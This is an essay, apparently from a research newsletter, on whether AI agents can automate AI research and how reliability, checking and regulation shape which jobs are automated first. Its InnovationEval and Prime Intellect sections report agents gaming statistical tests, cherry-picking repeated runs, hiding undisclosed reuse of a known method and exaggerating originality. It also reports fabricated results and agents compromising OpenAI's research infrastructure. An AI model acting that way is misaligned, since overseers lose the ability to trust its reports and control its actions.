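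Mastroianni also has some evidence that false results do little lasting harm. In Experimental History's *I'm so sorry for psychology's loss, whatever it is*, he discusses Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who faked at least 58 papers. As far as he can tell, no theory had to change when the fraud came to light. He also discusses a project that repeated 100 psychology studies, about 60% of which failed to replicate. He asked six colleagues how many of the 100 they could name. Four couldn't name any, one named one and another named three.

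The junk mail comparison works only if bad research is as easy to spot as junk mail, and much of it isn't. Mastroianni himself finds the evidence from psychology chilling, because it suggests that the papers hadn't mattered in the first place. When researchers build on each other's findings, as they do when they combine many improvements in one AI model, a false result can spoil work that depends on it.

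Mastroianni's claim is also about the long run. He accepts that bad ideas waste resources and that it can take more than a lifetime to work out which ideas are better. Although a science can recover from bad ideas over a century, a company deciding whether to replace its researchers with AI has to pay for wasted experiments when it runs them.

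## How well does trial and error work in AI research?

In some AI research, failed attempts use few resources and do no harm, and successes are easy to spot. An engineer who wants a calculation to run faster can let an agent rewrite the code a thousand times, time every version and keep the fastest. But an experiment on a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and researchers may still disagree afterwards about whether the idea was good.

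### When a computer can keep score

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system of the same name that improves computer programs by trial and error. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, the system keeps a collection of programs, each a possible solution to the same problem. A language model alters some of the better programs. An evaluator, which the user usually provides, scores the new versions, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. A bad program gets a low score but does no harm.

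AlphaEvolve sped up an important calculation in Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by 1%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company was regularly using the system to design chips by May 2026. The system had also found better rules for managing a computer's cache in two days, when similar work had previously taken people months.

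Automatic checking can make trial and error safe even where a mistake would be very expensive. AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. Nobody can patch a circuit after it is manufactured, but Google could verify beforehand that the new design still gave correct results.

People still have to define success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out how to steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. AlphaEvolve automates one of a researcher's tasks, searching for an answer, but adds another, writing a good evaluator.

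Training a small language model quickly is another problem with a clear score. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people rewrite the training code for a model with 124 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns) so that the model takes less time to reach a fixed level of skill at predicting text. Since May 2024 they have cut the training time from 45 minutes to about 1.4 minutes.

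Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, set an agent a similar task in March 2026. Over about two days it tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by about 11%. A 3% success rate was tolerable here, though it would not be in an insurance office, because each test took only about five minutes on one chip. If the chip cost $2.50 an hour, each test would have cost about 20 cents and each useful change about $7.

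The AI company Prime Intellect tried the same approach on a larger scale, using a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks and reduced the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The runs used about 14,000 hours of the company's spare chip time.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a further test in August, with 153 attempts by 18 models. Each agent had eight chips and no internet access. It started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, when the best human method needed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and GPT-5.5 8%. These are each model's best results, usually from at least three attempts. Two attempts by the same model typically ended about 54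 steps apart after a day.

Prime Intellect set rules to keep agents from winning by luck. Because training involves randomness, an agent had to train its model eight times from fixed starting points, and the average result had to beat the target by a margin. A method that didn't really reach the target had about a one in a thousand chance of passing. The company introduced rules like these after agents in earlier runs exploited the statistical test.

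None of the 153 attempts produced a fundamentally new method. The models mostly found the same ideas, all similar to published ones, but they differed greatly in how they ran experiments. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad result, or took a crash caused by their own bug as proof that the idea was wrong. Stronger models repeated tests that gave borderline results and retried failed ideas when the rest of the method had changed.

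AI can also beat people at safety research when the goal is measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, out of AI models. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. However, eight hours is a short time for a person to develop a training method, and public tests already existed for the behaviour the agents had to reduce.

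### Why easy improvements run out

Even if agents succeed at this kind of work, adding more of them may not keep producing improvements at the same rate. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks apples faster and more cheaply than a person but can't reach the top of the tree. Once the robot has picked the low apples, running it longer achieves almost nothing.

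In their model, people can find every possible improvement, but agents can find only a share λ of them. Spending *x* on people and *y* on agents leaves this share of the improvements undiscovered:

λ*e*^(−*hx* − *ay*) + (1 − λ)*e*^(−*hx*)

Here *h* and *a* measure how quickly people and agents find improvements for a given amount of money. The first term covers the improvements both can find, and the second covers those only people can find. The second term doesn't shrink however much a lab spends on agents.

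The table gives a hypothetical case in which agents can reach half of the improvements and find them ten times as fast as people for the same money. If people spent $1 million searching without agents, they would find 63% of all the improvements.

| Total spending | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone | Found by the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 32% | 10% | 32% |
| $200,000 | 43% | 18% | 43% |
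| $500,000 | 50% | 39% | 58% |
| $1 million | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| $2 million | 50% | 86% | 91% |

In this example, agents are far ahead at first, but people overtake them once spending reaches about $690,000. The best plan is to spend about the first $220,000 on agents and the rest on people.

The model predicts that progress will jump each time a more capable agent appears, with diminishing returns until the next one. Agents should also get further if they start from a method that people have already improved, and running the same agent twice shouldn't double the result. Cunningham and Shetty's loose estimates of what agents could add to a well-studied problem in March 2026 ranged from about a week to about a month of professional work.

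They support the idea of low-hanging fruit with evidence from the speedrun. Two of the improvements credited to AI systems reduced training time by only about 1% each, while Muon, a training algorithm that people developed in the contest, reduced it by 21%. But unoriginal improvements can matter too. Importing FlexAttention, an existing piece of software, produced a 30% speedup.

Fable 5's results in August fit the theoretical model. Fable 5 closed about 41% of the gap in one day, then took more than a week to close the next 41%. But the contrast with GPT-5.5 suggests that the difficulty of the problems agents can solve can rise a lot from one AI model to the next. Something similar has happened in mathematics, where AI was mainly solving the easier open problems in March but has since solved some extremely hard ones. Human researchers may therefore not keep their advantage on the hardest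 problems for long.

Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge several simplifications. Their searchers don't use what they have already found to decide where to look next, and a human discovery doesn't bring new improvements within an agent's reach. The basic model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so progress depends only on thinking.

### Inventing a training method

InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents can discover a new method, was harder than the speedrun. Owen and Bye asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to develop a new post-training technique. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could use the internet.

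Each agent had 3,000 hours of chip time, worth thousands of dollars. It had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results until it beat a strong existing method or gave up. A computer could still calculate the score, but the agent had to invent a technique instead of tuning an existing one.

GPT-5.6 Sol at first appeared to achieve 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of time. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

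Both models exaggerated what they had done. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the better scores. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even if the method is useless. Making many attempts is attractive because the best one scores higher than a typical one, but for the same reason it can produce a false discovery.

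The transcripts showed that the models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were. R&D World reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 acknowledges cases of the model fabricating research results. A lab that used such agents would have to pay somebody to check all of their claims, even the unremarkable ones.

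A shortage of ideas doesn't fully explain the failure. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently learned about SDPO in training but still didn't match it. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several experiments gave poor results. Fable 5 didn't fully match SDPO either, even when given the text of the original paper.

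InnovationEval compares agents with a human project known to have succeeded. Many human researchers would also fail to invent something as good as SDPO with 3,000 hours of chip time, and most of those failures are never published. A lab might find an agent that succeeded once in 50 tries very useful, but a test with a few attempts would probably record only failures. So the results are better evidence that agents are unreliable at this work than that trial and error with them could never be worthwhile.

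### Two unpublished papers

Much of AI research has no score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two human-written papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data.

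The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 each for inference, and further credit for experiments. They had to write a paper good enough for the conference, and the researchers who wrote the original paper graded it. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the human researchers without seeing their answer.

Agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. In a survey beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about it expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Humans helped only by repairing a bug in the software that ran the agents, extending the deadline by a day and asking for clearer writing.

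The authors nevertheless clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments badly chosen and the writing hard to follow. In the paper on tables, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the reviewers' own first approaches. But they dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests that couldn't show whether the ideas would work. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and didn't look for another in the more than 100 hours it had left. Both finished with more than half of their inference budget unspent.

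Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent spent its budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing its chosen method properly. It used real data, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial examples, but it too made no original contribution.

Unlike the models in InnovationEval, these agents didn't hide bad results. They dropped exciting claims that the evidence contradicted, and in five cases the main agent caught invented or misleading results from its helpers. A lab would much rather get a failure reported honestly than a false success, because the failure takes less work to check.

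The sample is tiny. Even if agents succeeded at one such project in five, they would fail three in a row about half the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. And the agents had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result.

### Where did the agents go wrong?

The case for trial and error depends on rare, outstanding ideas, and these tests give little sign that agents can produce them. But the agents had enough reasonable ideas to begin with, and many of their failures came later, when they had to choose which ones to test properly.

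Rejecting a good idea too early is a serious mistake. If an agent's first test passes 90% of good ideas, a lab loses one in ten. If it passes only 20%, the lab needs four and a half times as many good ideas as it would at 90% to get the same number of successes. The lab may never notice the problem, since nobody checks the ideas an agent has rejected. In Prime Intellect's August runs, one model twice rejected a useful technique because of its own bugs.

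The agents were better at recognising failure than at responding to it. In the shadow evaluations, they asked a separate AI reviewer to judge their drafts, and over about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have gone back and tried something else.

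A lab might be able to work around this by discarding whatever the AI reviewer rejects and starting again with a new agent, which is the kind of trial and error the argument requires. But that works only if the reviewer accepts good papers. The experiment can't show whether it does, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have rejected them too.

Nobody has measured how much of the work at a leading lab resembles the speedrun rather than the two papers. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the shadow evaluations, argue in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that companies already use agents productively to make AI systems more efficient, because efficiency is easy to measure. If the results of most research were that easy to measure, agents could take over much of it without learning to choose better questions, though people would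 still have to do the rest.

### What an experiment costs

Even an agent with good judgement needs computing power to test its ideas. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025), an early draft, argues that the value of AI depends on whether the results of ideas follow a pattern. If the results are random, thinking harder doesn't help, and progress depends on how many ideas people can test. If good ideas resemble each other or follow some deeper rule, AI could predict which ones will work and make many experiments unnecessary.

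Training experiments vary enormously in size. OpenRSI, a project that is building tests for AI research agents, lists a pre-training task in which each run needs 18,432 H100 chip-hours. That is about as much chip time as 221,000 of Karpathy's five-minute tests. Cunningham and Shetty expect pre-training to be hard for agents because learning whether a change works at full size takes a lot of time and money.

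Labs can save a lot of money by testing ideas on small models first. Suppose a small test costs $100, a full-size test costs $50,000, and 20 of 1,000 ideas are good. Suppose also that the full-size test is always right and that the lab runs it only on ideas that pass the small test. The table shows the cost of each good idea the lab finds.

| Small test | Ideas tested at full size | Good ideas found | Cost per good idea |
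|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 | $2.5 million |
| Passes 90% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones | 67 | 18 | about $190,000 |
| Passes 50% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones | 206 | 10 | about $1 million |

An accurate small test makes trial and error about 13 times cheaper. With the less accurate test, each success costs more than five times as much as with the accurate one, and the lab loses half of its good ideas. Even a test that measures small models perfectly can be this inaccurate if large models behave differently.

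Some methods found on small models also work on larger ones. Muon came from the speedrun's 124-million-parameter model, and it also worked for training Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. The best methods in the study by Chen and colleagues also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained. But Muon is famous because it succeeded, and plenty of other speedrun tricks may be useless in larger models. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from the contest would scale up. Small tests can also miss ideas that only help large models.

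### When one fault spoils the rest

Labs eventually have to combine their best ideas in one large training run, where errors are much more harmful. If a lab adds 20 changes and each has a 98% chance of causing no trouble at full size, the chance that all of them will be fine is only 67%. Changes can also interfere with each other. In Prime Intellect's August runs, one model deleted two techniques that had helped set its previous record, because a later change had made them useless.

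The cost of a fault depends mostly on how soon somebody notices it. A training run on 10,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each costs $25,000 an hour. If a researcher spots a bug that spoils the training within an hour, the lab can fix it and go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. If nobody spots it for ten days, the lab may have to throw away $6 million of work.

Agents working on their own can also do harm beyond a failed experiment. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Such interruptions are a serious setback for a lab racing its competitors.

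OpenAI describes AI research as a series of steps that must all go right: designing improvements, writing tests for models, building the infrastructure, catching bugs and adding the best ideas to a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process, which makes research partly a weak-link problem. The problem is less severe than in surgery, because a broken test delays a new model only until somebody repairs it, while a surgeon often can't undo a mistake.

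A lab can therefore accept many more mistakes from an agent that proposes ideas and tests them on small models than from one that runs the final training. This fits how OpenAI divided work in September, when people still decided whether to scale up a system.

Agents can still make the later steps more reliable without taking them over. OpenAI's researchers increasingly use them to monitor training runs and troubleshoot infrastructure, and one team there has stopped holding help sessions for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. In the nanoGPT speedrun, an AI system discovered that the training code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. An agent is useful as an extra check even if it sometimes misses faults, but it would have to be far more reliable before a lab let it manage an expensive training run alone.

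## Do jobs that demand reliability come later?

A lab can let an AI agent botch hundreds of small experiments, far more failures than a hospital could accept from a surgical robot. People who expect AI to take over research early therefore tend to expect it to take over jobs like surgery late. They could be right about surgery, but reliability may not be the reason. A surgeon also needs skilled hands and a medical licence, and somebody has to pay when an operation goes wrong. Any of these could hold back even a surgical robot that never made a mistake.

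Other jobs help to separate the need for reliability from the need for dexterity and from legal restrictions. A driver's mistake can kill, as a surgeon's can, but driving takes no great dexterity. Reading a scan or prescribing a cream takes even less. Some software has to work every time, but no law restricts who may write it.

### What surgical robots can do

In July 2025 a team led by Johns Hopkins University reported in *Science Robotics* that a robot called SRT-H, which had learned from videos of surgeons at work, performed a key stage of gallbladder removal with nobody controlling it. The robot clipped and cut the duct and the artery on eight gallbladders from dead pigs. It completed all 17 steps every time and corrected several of its own errors, though it was slower than an expert surgeon.

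This is good evidence of dexterity but weak evidence of reliability. A robot that fails 30% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Surgeons injure the bile duct in roughly three of every 1,000 keyhole gallbladder removals, so showing that a robot does no worse would take about 1,000 operations without that injury. The robot was also tested on dead tissue, which doesn't bleed or move with a patient's breathing.

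For decades, computers have guided the laser that reshapes the cornea in eye surgery, while a surgeon prepares the eye and supervises. An error could blind the patient, but the computer can calculate the whole cut in advance and detect the most obvious problem, eye movement, within milliseconds. A camera tracks the eye, and the machine pauses the laser if the eye moves too far.

### From demonstration to driverless taxi

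In 1995 a computer steered a minivan for 98% of a 2,800-mile trip across the United States, while two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University worked the pedals. Waymo, a sister company of Google, did not open a driverless taxi service to the general public until 25 years later, in the suburbs of Phoenix.

Much of the work in between went into situations that rarely come up. This work was slow, judging by figures the company gave California's regulators. Its test drivers took over from the computer about once every 1,200 miles in 2015 and once every 30,000 miles in 2020. That is a 24-fold improvement in five years, or about three and a half years for each tenfold reduction in errors. The figures are rough, since the company decided which takeovers counted and the test routes changed.

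Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving AI for five years, gave a similar account in a 2025 interview. He said that going from 90% reliability to 99% took about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%, and he thought Tesla had managed two or three such steps while he was there. If he is right, a system that works nine times in ten in a demonstration can be close to useful as a research tool but still need most of the work required to make a driverless taxi.

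Proving that a system is reliable also gets harder as it improves. If a car drives *n* miles without a certain kind of crash, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* per mile, at the usual 95% confidence level. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. To show that its death rate was no more than a tenth of that, it would need ten times as many miles. By comparison, Karpathy's agent could test an idea for faster training in five minutes.

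Waymo has now driven about that far. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions that drivers would typically report to the police in its first million miles without a human driver. By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles, according to Waymo. Over that distance its cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, whoever was at fault, whereas average human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, bad luck could easily have added several more, but even nine would have been about 85% fewer than for human drivers.

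The advantage is smaller for rear-end collisions, where injury crashes were 48% less common than with human drivers, compared with 96% at junctions. The comparison also leaves out motorways, and analysts cited in Quartz (2026) caution that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

Waymo's robotaxi service has grown past the experimental stage. It reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October, the company was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). State data compiled for Hubbard (2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*) show 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September.

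So AI already does a taxi driver's work in parts of these cities, while no AI yet does the whole of an AI researcher's job. This counts against the view that a high standard of reliability is enough to make a job's automation come later than that of AI research. It counts less against the weaker claim that such a standard adds years between the first good demonstration and the first real use. Work on automated driving had a head start of decades, with specialised systems and billions of dollars, and needed most of that time. For a remote job that demands the same reliability and that AI is only now learning, most of the delay may still be ahead.

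Dexterity aside, driving also has the advantage over surgery that it's easier to interrupt safely. When a Waymo car can't handle a situation, it can usually slow down, pull over and get help from a person at the company, but a surgeon can't always stop halfway through an operation.

### Why hospitals still hire radiologists

Radiology is closer to a remote job, since many radiologists read scans from home. It is also very well paid, so by the argument from pay it should have been among the first jobs automated. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did.

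AI now reads many scans well. In the Swedish MASAI trial, about 106,000 women had breast screening with or without AI support. The radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do. Yet demand for radiologists stayed strong. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and radiologists' average pay had reached $520,000, according to Deena Mousa's article that year in the magazine *Works in Progress*.

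Mousa gives several reasons why radiologists still have jobs, and only some of them concern reliability. AI models often do worse at hospitals whose scans they weren't trained on. But radiologists in one study spent only 36% of their time reading images, and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors. Regulators and insurers are wary of scans that no doctor has read. Hospitals may also order more scans when reading them becomes faster. A perfectly reliable scan reader would still leave radiologists with a lot to do, so their continued employment is weak evidence that unreliability is what holds AI back.

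Doctors who check an AI's readings still miss many of its errors, so this safeguard works less well than it might seem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the right grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. Less experienced radiologists did much worse when it was wrong.

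### Reliability or the law?

People who expect AI research to be automated early usually count light regulation and tolerance for error as separate reasons. The two are hard to tell apart because governments regulate dangerous work most heavily, and often tighten the rules after an accident. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. California suspended the company's permits, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following year. The suspension was a regulatory obstacle that arose from the car's failure and from how Cruise had reported it.

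Places where the law gave permission early help separate the effects of technology and regulation. Texas has allowed cars with no driver since 2017, but driverless taxis didn't carry passengers in Austin until the end of 2022. The main obstacle during those five years was probably the technology. In San Francisco, Waymo was already giving driverless rides while it waited for state approval to charge the general public for them, which came in August 2023. Regulation caused at least some of that delay.

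Utah is now trying something similar with prescriptions. In October 2026 the state let an AI from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, then reviews the AI's decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and from then on checks only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The pilot lasts a year, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

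These stages can catch common mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI makes no serious error with 100 patients, its true rate of serious errors could still be about 3%, and after 500 it could be 0.6%. Nobody would license an airline pilot on such evidence. It may be enough to let an AI choose acne creams, because a bad choice usually means irritated skin or a few wasted weeks, and the patient can stop using the cream.

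The pilot could also show whether the law or the AI's unreliability was the bigger obstacle. Utah's approval presumably didn't make the AI any better, so if physicians change almost none of the first 100 prescriptions, the law was probably what had kept it from prescribing. If they change one in ten, the AI wasn't ready, and the law was protecting patients. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two more pilots that Utah added, for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy. Results from all three would be more informative, because mistakes do different amounts of harm in each.

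Liability can delay automation even where the law allows it. A doctor who relies on an AI's diagnosis risks a lawsuit if it is wrong, while the hospital may keep most of the savings. In 2018 American regulators authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects eye disease in people with diabetes without a doctor reading the images. Its developer agreed to take responsibility for the system's errors and bought malpractice insurance. In the trial that led to approval, IDx-DR missed about one case in eight. That was tolerable partly because the disease usually progresses slowly and patients can be tested again the next year. Regulation and liability therefore don't always keep a rather unreliable system out of medical use.

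Dangerous or expensive work with few legal restrictions also helps test whether regulation alone explains why some jobs are automated later. If it did, companies would hand this work to AI as readily as any other. No law requires a human to decide whether to start a large training run, yet people at OpenAI were still making that decision in September 2026. The company would lose its own money if the run failed, which seems to be reason enough for caution.

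### Work that a computer can check

Formal verification is the best counterexample to the idea that jobs demanding reliability will be automated later. It means writing a mathematical proof that a program always behaves in a certain way, rather than relying on tests that might miss something important. One false step invalidates the proof, so this is an almost pure weak-link problem. It has also taken a lot of labor, with about 20 person-years spent verifying seL4, the core of an operating system.

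Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that many programs reuse. The work started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether any make it crash. Anthropic and its partner Theorem restated what each test checked as a mathematical claim covering every possible input under 64 megabytes, far more than testing could ever try. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports 239 proved entry points after a few weeks' work.

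Claude didn't have to be reliable to do this, because a small program, the kernel of a proof assistant called Rocq, checked every step. As Kleppmann (2025) had argued the year before in *Prediction*, it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for the project, according to Keles (2026) in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. A person reading 1,000 lines an hour would need about 500 working years to read them.

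Mathematics is a similar case. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely by itself for 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. In 2024, mathematicians had started a multi-year project to do the same. Claude's version contains 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each had a 99.99% chance of being right and nobody checked them, the chance that all were right would be only about 5%.

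When people have to check the results, the same company's models produce a backlog. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview search 281 open-source projects for security flaws, and it reported 23,019 candidates. By late May 2026 outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. About 91% of those were real, so the AI was fairly accurate, but Anthropic didn't have enough people to check the rest. Repairs are also slow. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 disclosed flaws in early November, and the company knew of patches for 629.

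### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only what is in its specification, which somebody has to write. *The proof is in the spec*, by Tolmach and Klaus (2026), argues that as proofs get easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the program's surroundings. Anthropic and Theorem avoided much of this work because programmers had already written the fuzz tests. Their proofs also assume a simplified computer and operating system, and they don't rule out other kinds of bug, so a library proven not to crash could still give the wrong answer.

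An agent that writes its own specification could define "safe" so loosely that every program qualifies. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) proposes an automatic test for proofs that pass the checker but aren't tied to any stated requirement. The test can't detect a requirement that is always true, so it would miss the worst specifications. A person still has to compare those specifications with what users need.

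Where the specification is sound, the proofs seem reliable. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a program with a computer-checked proof. The tests found no memory errors in the program itself, and the two bugs they found were both outside the part the proofs covered. *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, by the verification company Cryspen, describes the same experience over a decade of projects, with bugs appearing in the unverified code around large verified components.

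In this case AI automated a task rather than a whole job, and few people did that task because it cost so much. The counterexample therefore doesn't show that AI can replace software engineers before researchers, only that it can do extremely demanding work early if a machine can check whether the work is correct.

### Catching errors before they do harm

Whether an unreliable AI can do a job depends on how many errors the job tolerates and on how many somebody catches in time. Let *e* be the share of tasks in which the AI makes a serious error, *d* the share of those errors that a check catches before they do harm, and *t* the highest rate of harmful errors that the job can tolerate. The AI is good enough when

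*e* × (1 − *d*) ≤ *t*

Suppose a job can tolerate one harmful error in 10,000 tasks.

| Share of errors caught in time | Highest error rate the AI can have |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 10 |

A job that tolerates one harmful error in 100 tasks but has no check also needs an AI that is wrong at most once in 100 tasks, so it is no easier to automate than the stricter job with a check that catches 99% of errors. A job's need for reliability therefore doesn't determine whether it is automated before or after other jobs, unless errors are about equally easy to catch in all of them.

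The check also has to be cheap and fast enough. A second radiologist can catch some of an AI's mistakes, but paying one to read every scan uses up much of the saving. There is hardly time for a check in a moving car, so a driverless car has to be very reliable.

Remote jobs differ in the same way. Payroll has to be right every month, but a computer can compare each payment with the employee's contract and last month's figure, so it would catch most of an agent's mistakes before anyone was paid. A lawyer's advice on an unusual contract may look fine for years, until the two sides have a dispute and a court reads the clause differently. Both jobs demand reliability, but an unreliable agent could take over much more of the payroll work.

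Some AI research is much harder to check than the rest. A lab can measure in seconds whether a calculation runs faster, but somebody has to notice when an agent reports only its luckiest result, and a flaw that appears only in a full-size model may cost millions of dollars to discover. Payroll could therefore be automated before the research that is hard to check, even though employers tolerate far fewer mistakes in payroll than labs do in their ideas.

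## What else would lead AI companies to automate their own research first?

AI companies might automate their own research before jobs like payroll for reasons unrelated to salaries, reasoning ability or tolerance for error. They choose what to train their models to do, and they know their own work best. They can give a new agent to their staff as soon as it works, without having to sell it to anyone. Automating research also gives a lab a better next model, not just the savings it would get from automating payroll. AI research is lightly regulated too. Any of these factors could lead companies to automate it first, even if researchers were badly paid.

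### Records of their own work

An AI company can observe directly how its agents fail at AI research. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that the company has complete access to the environment where a research agent works. Its staff can study what went wrong, then write better examples and tests. If the company sells an agent to an insurer and the insurer cancels, it may never learn what the agent did wrong.

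Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows what such access makes possible. The company reviewed sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing, and found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed several Claude models the work up to each of those moments and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It favored Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. It favored Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

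Those scores overstate the models' ability, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have chosen better. But hardly anyone outside an AI lab could have built the test, because it requires a full record of how research went, including the dead ends that published papers leave out.

Anthropic could also adopt its own tools without persuading a customer to use them. Before it released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's new code. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%. An insurer would probably want a security review, a contract and a connection to its old claims software before letting an agent handle any claims.

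### Why data on other jobs is scarce

Forethought estimates that today's language models are trained on 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person takes in over a lifetime. Programming can supply enough data because code is the work itself, and programmers have put huge amounts of it online. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most other jobs the internet has only descriptions and advice, not records of the steps people took. Learning a job that way is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. Reed says Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

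AI companies fill some of the gaps with reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that score a model's attempts automatically. Reed cites the start-up Mechanize, where an engineer spends about a week on each environment to fix one known weakness in a leading model. If a job needed 500 environments, building them would take one engineer about ten years, which a lab would gladly pay for to automate its own research. Doing the same for a thousand occupations would take 10,000 years of engineers' time, or $5 billion if each engineer costs $500,000 a year.

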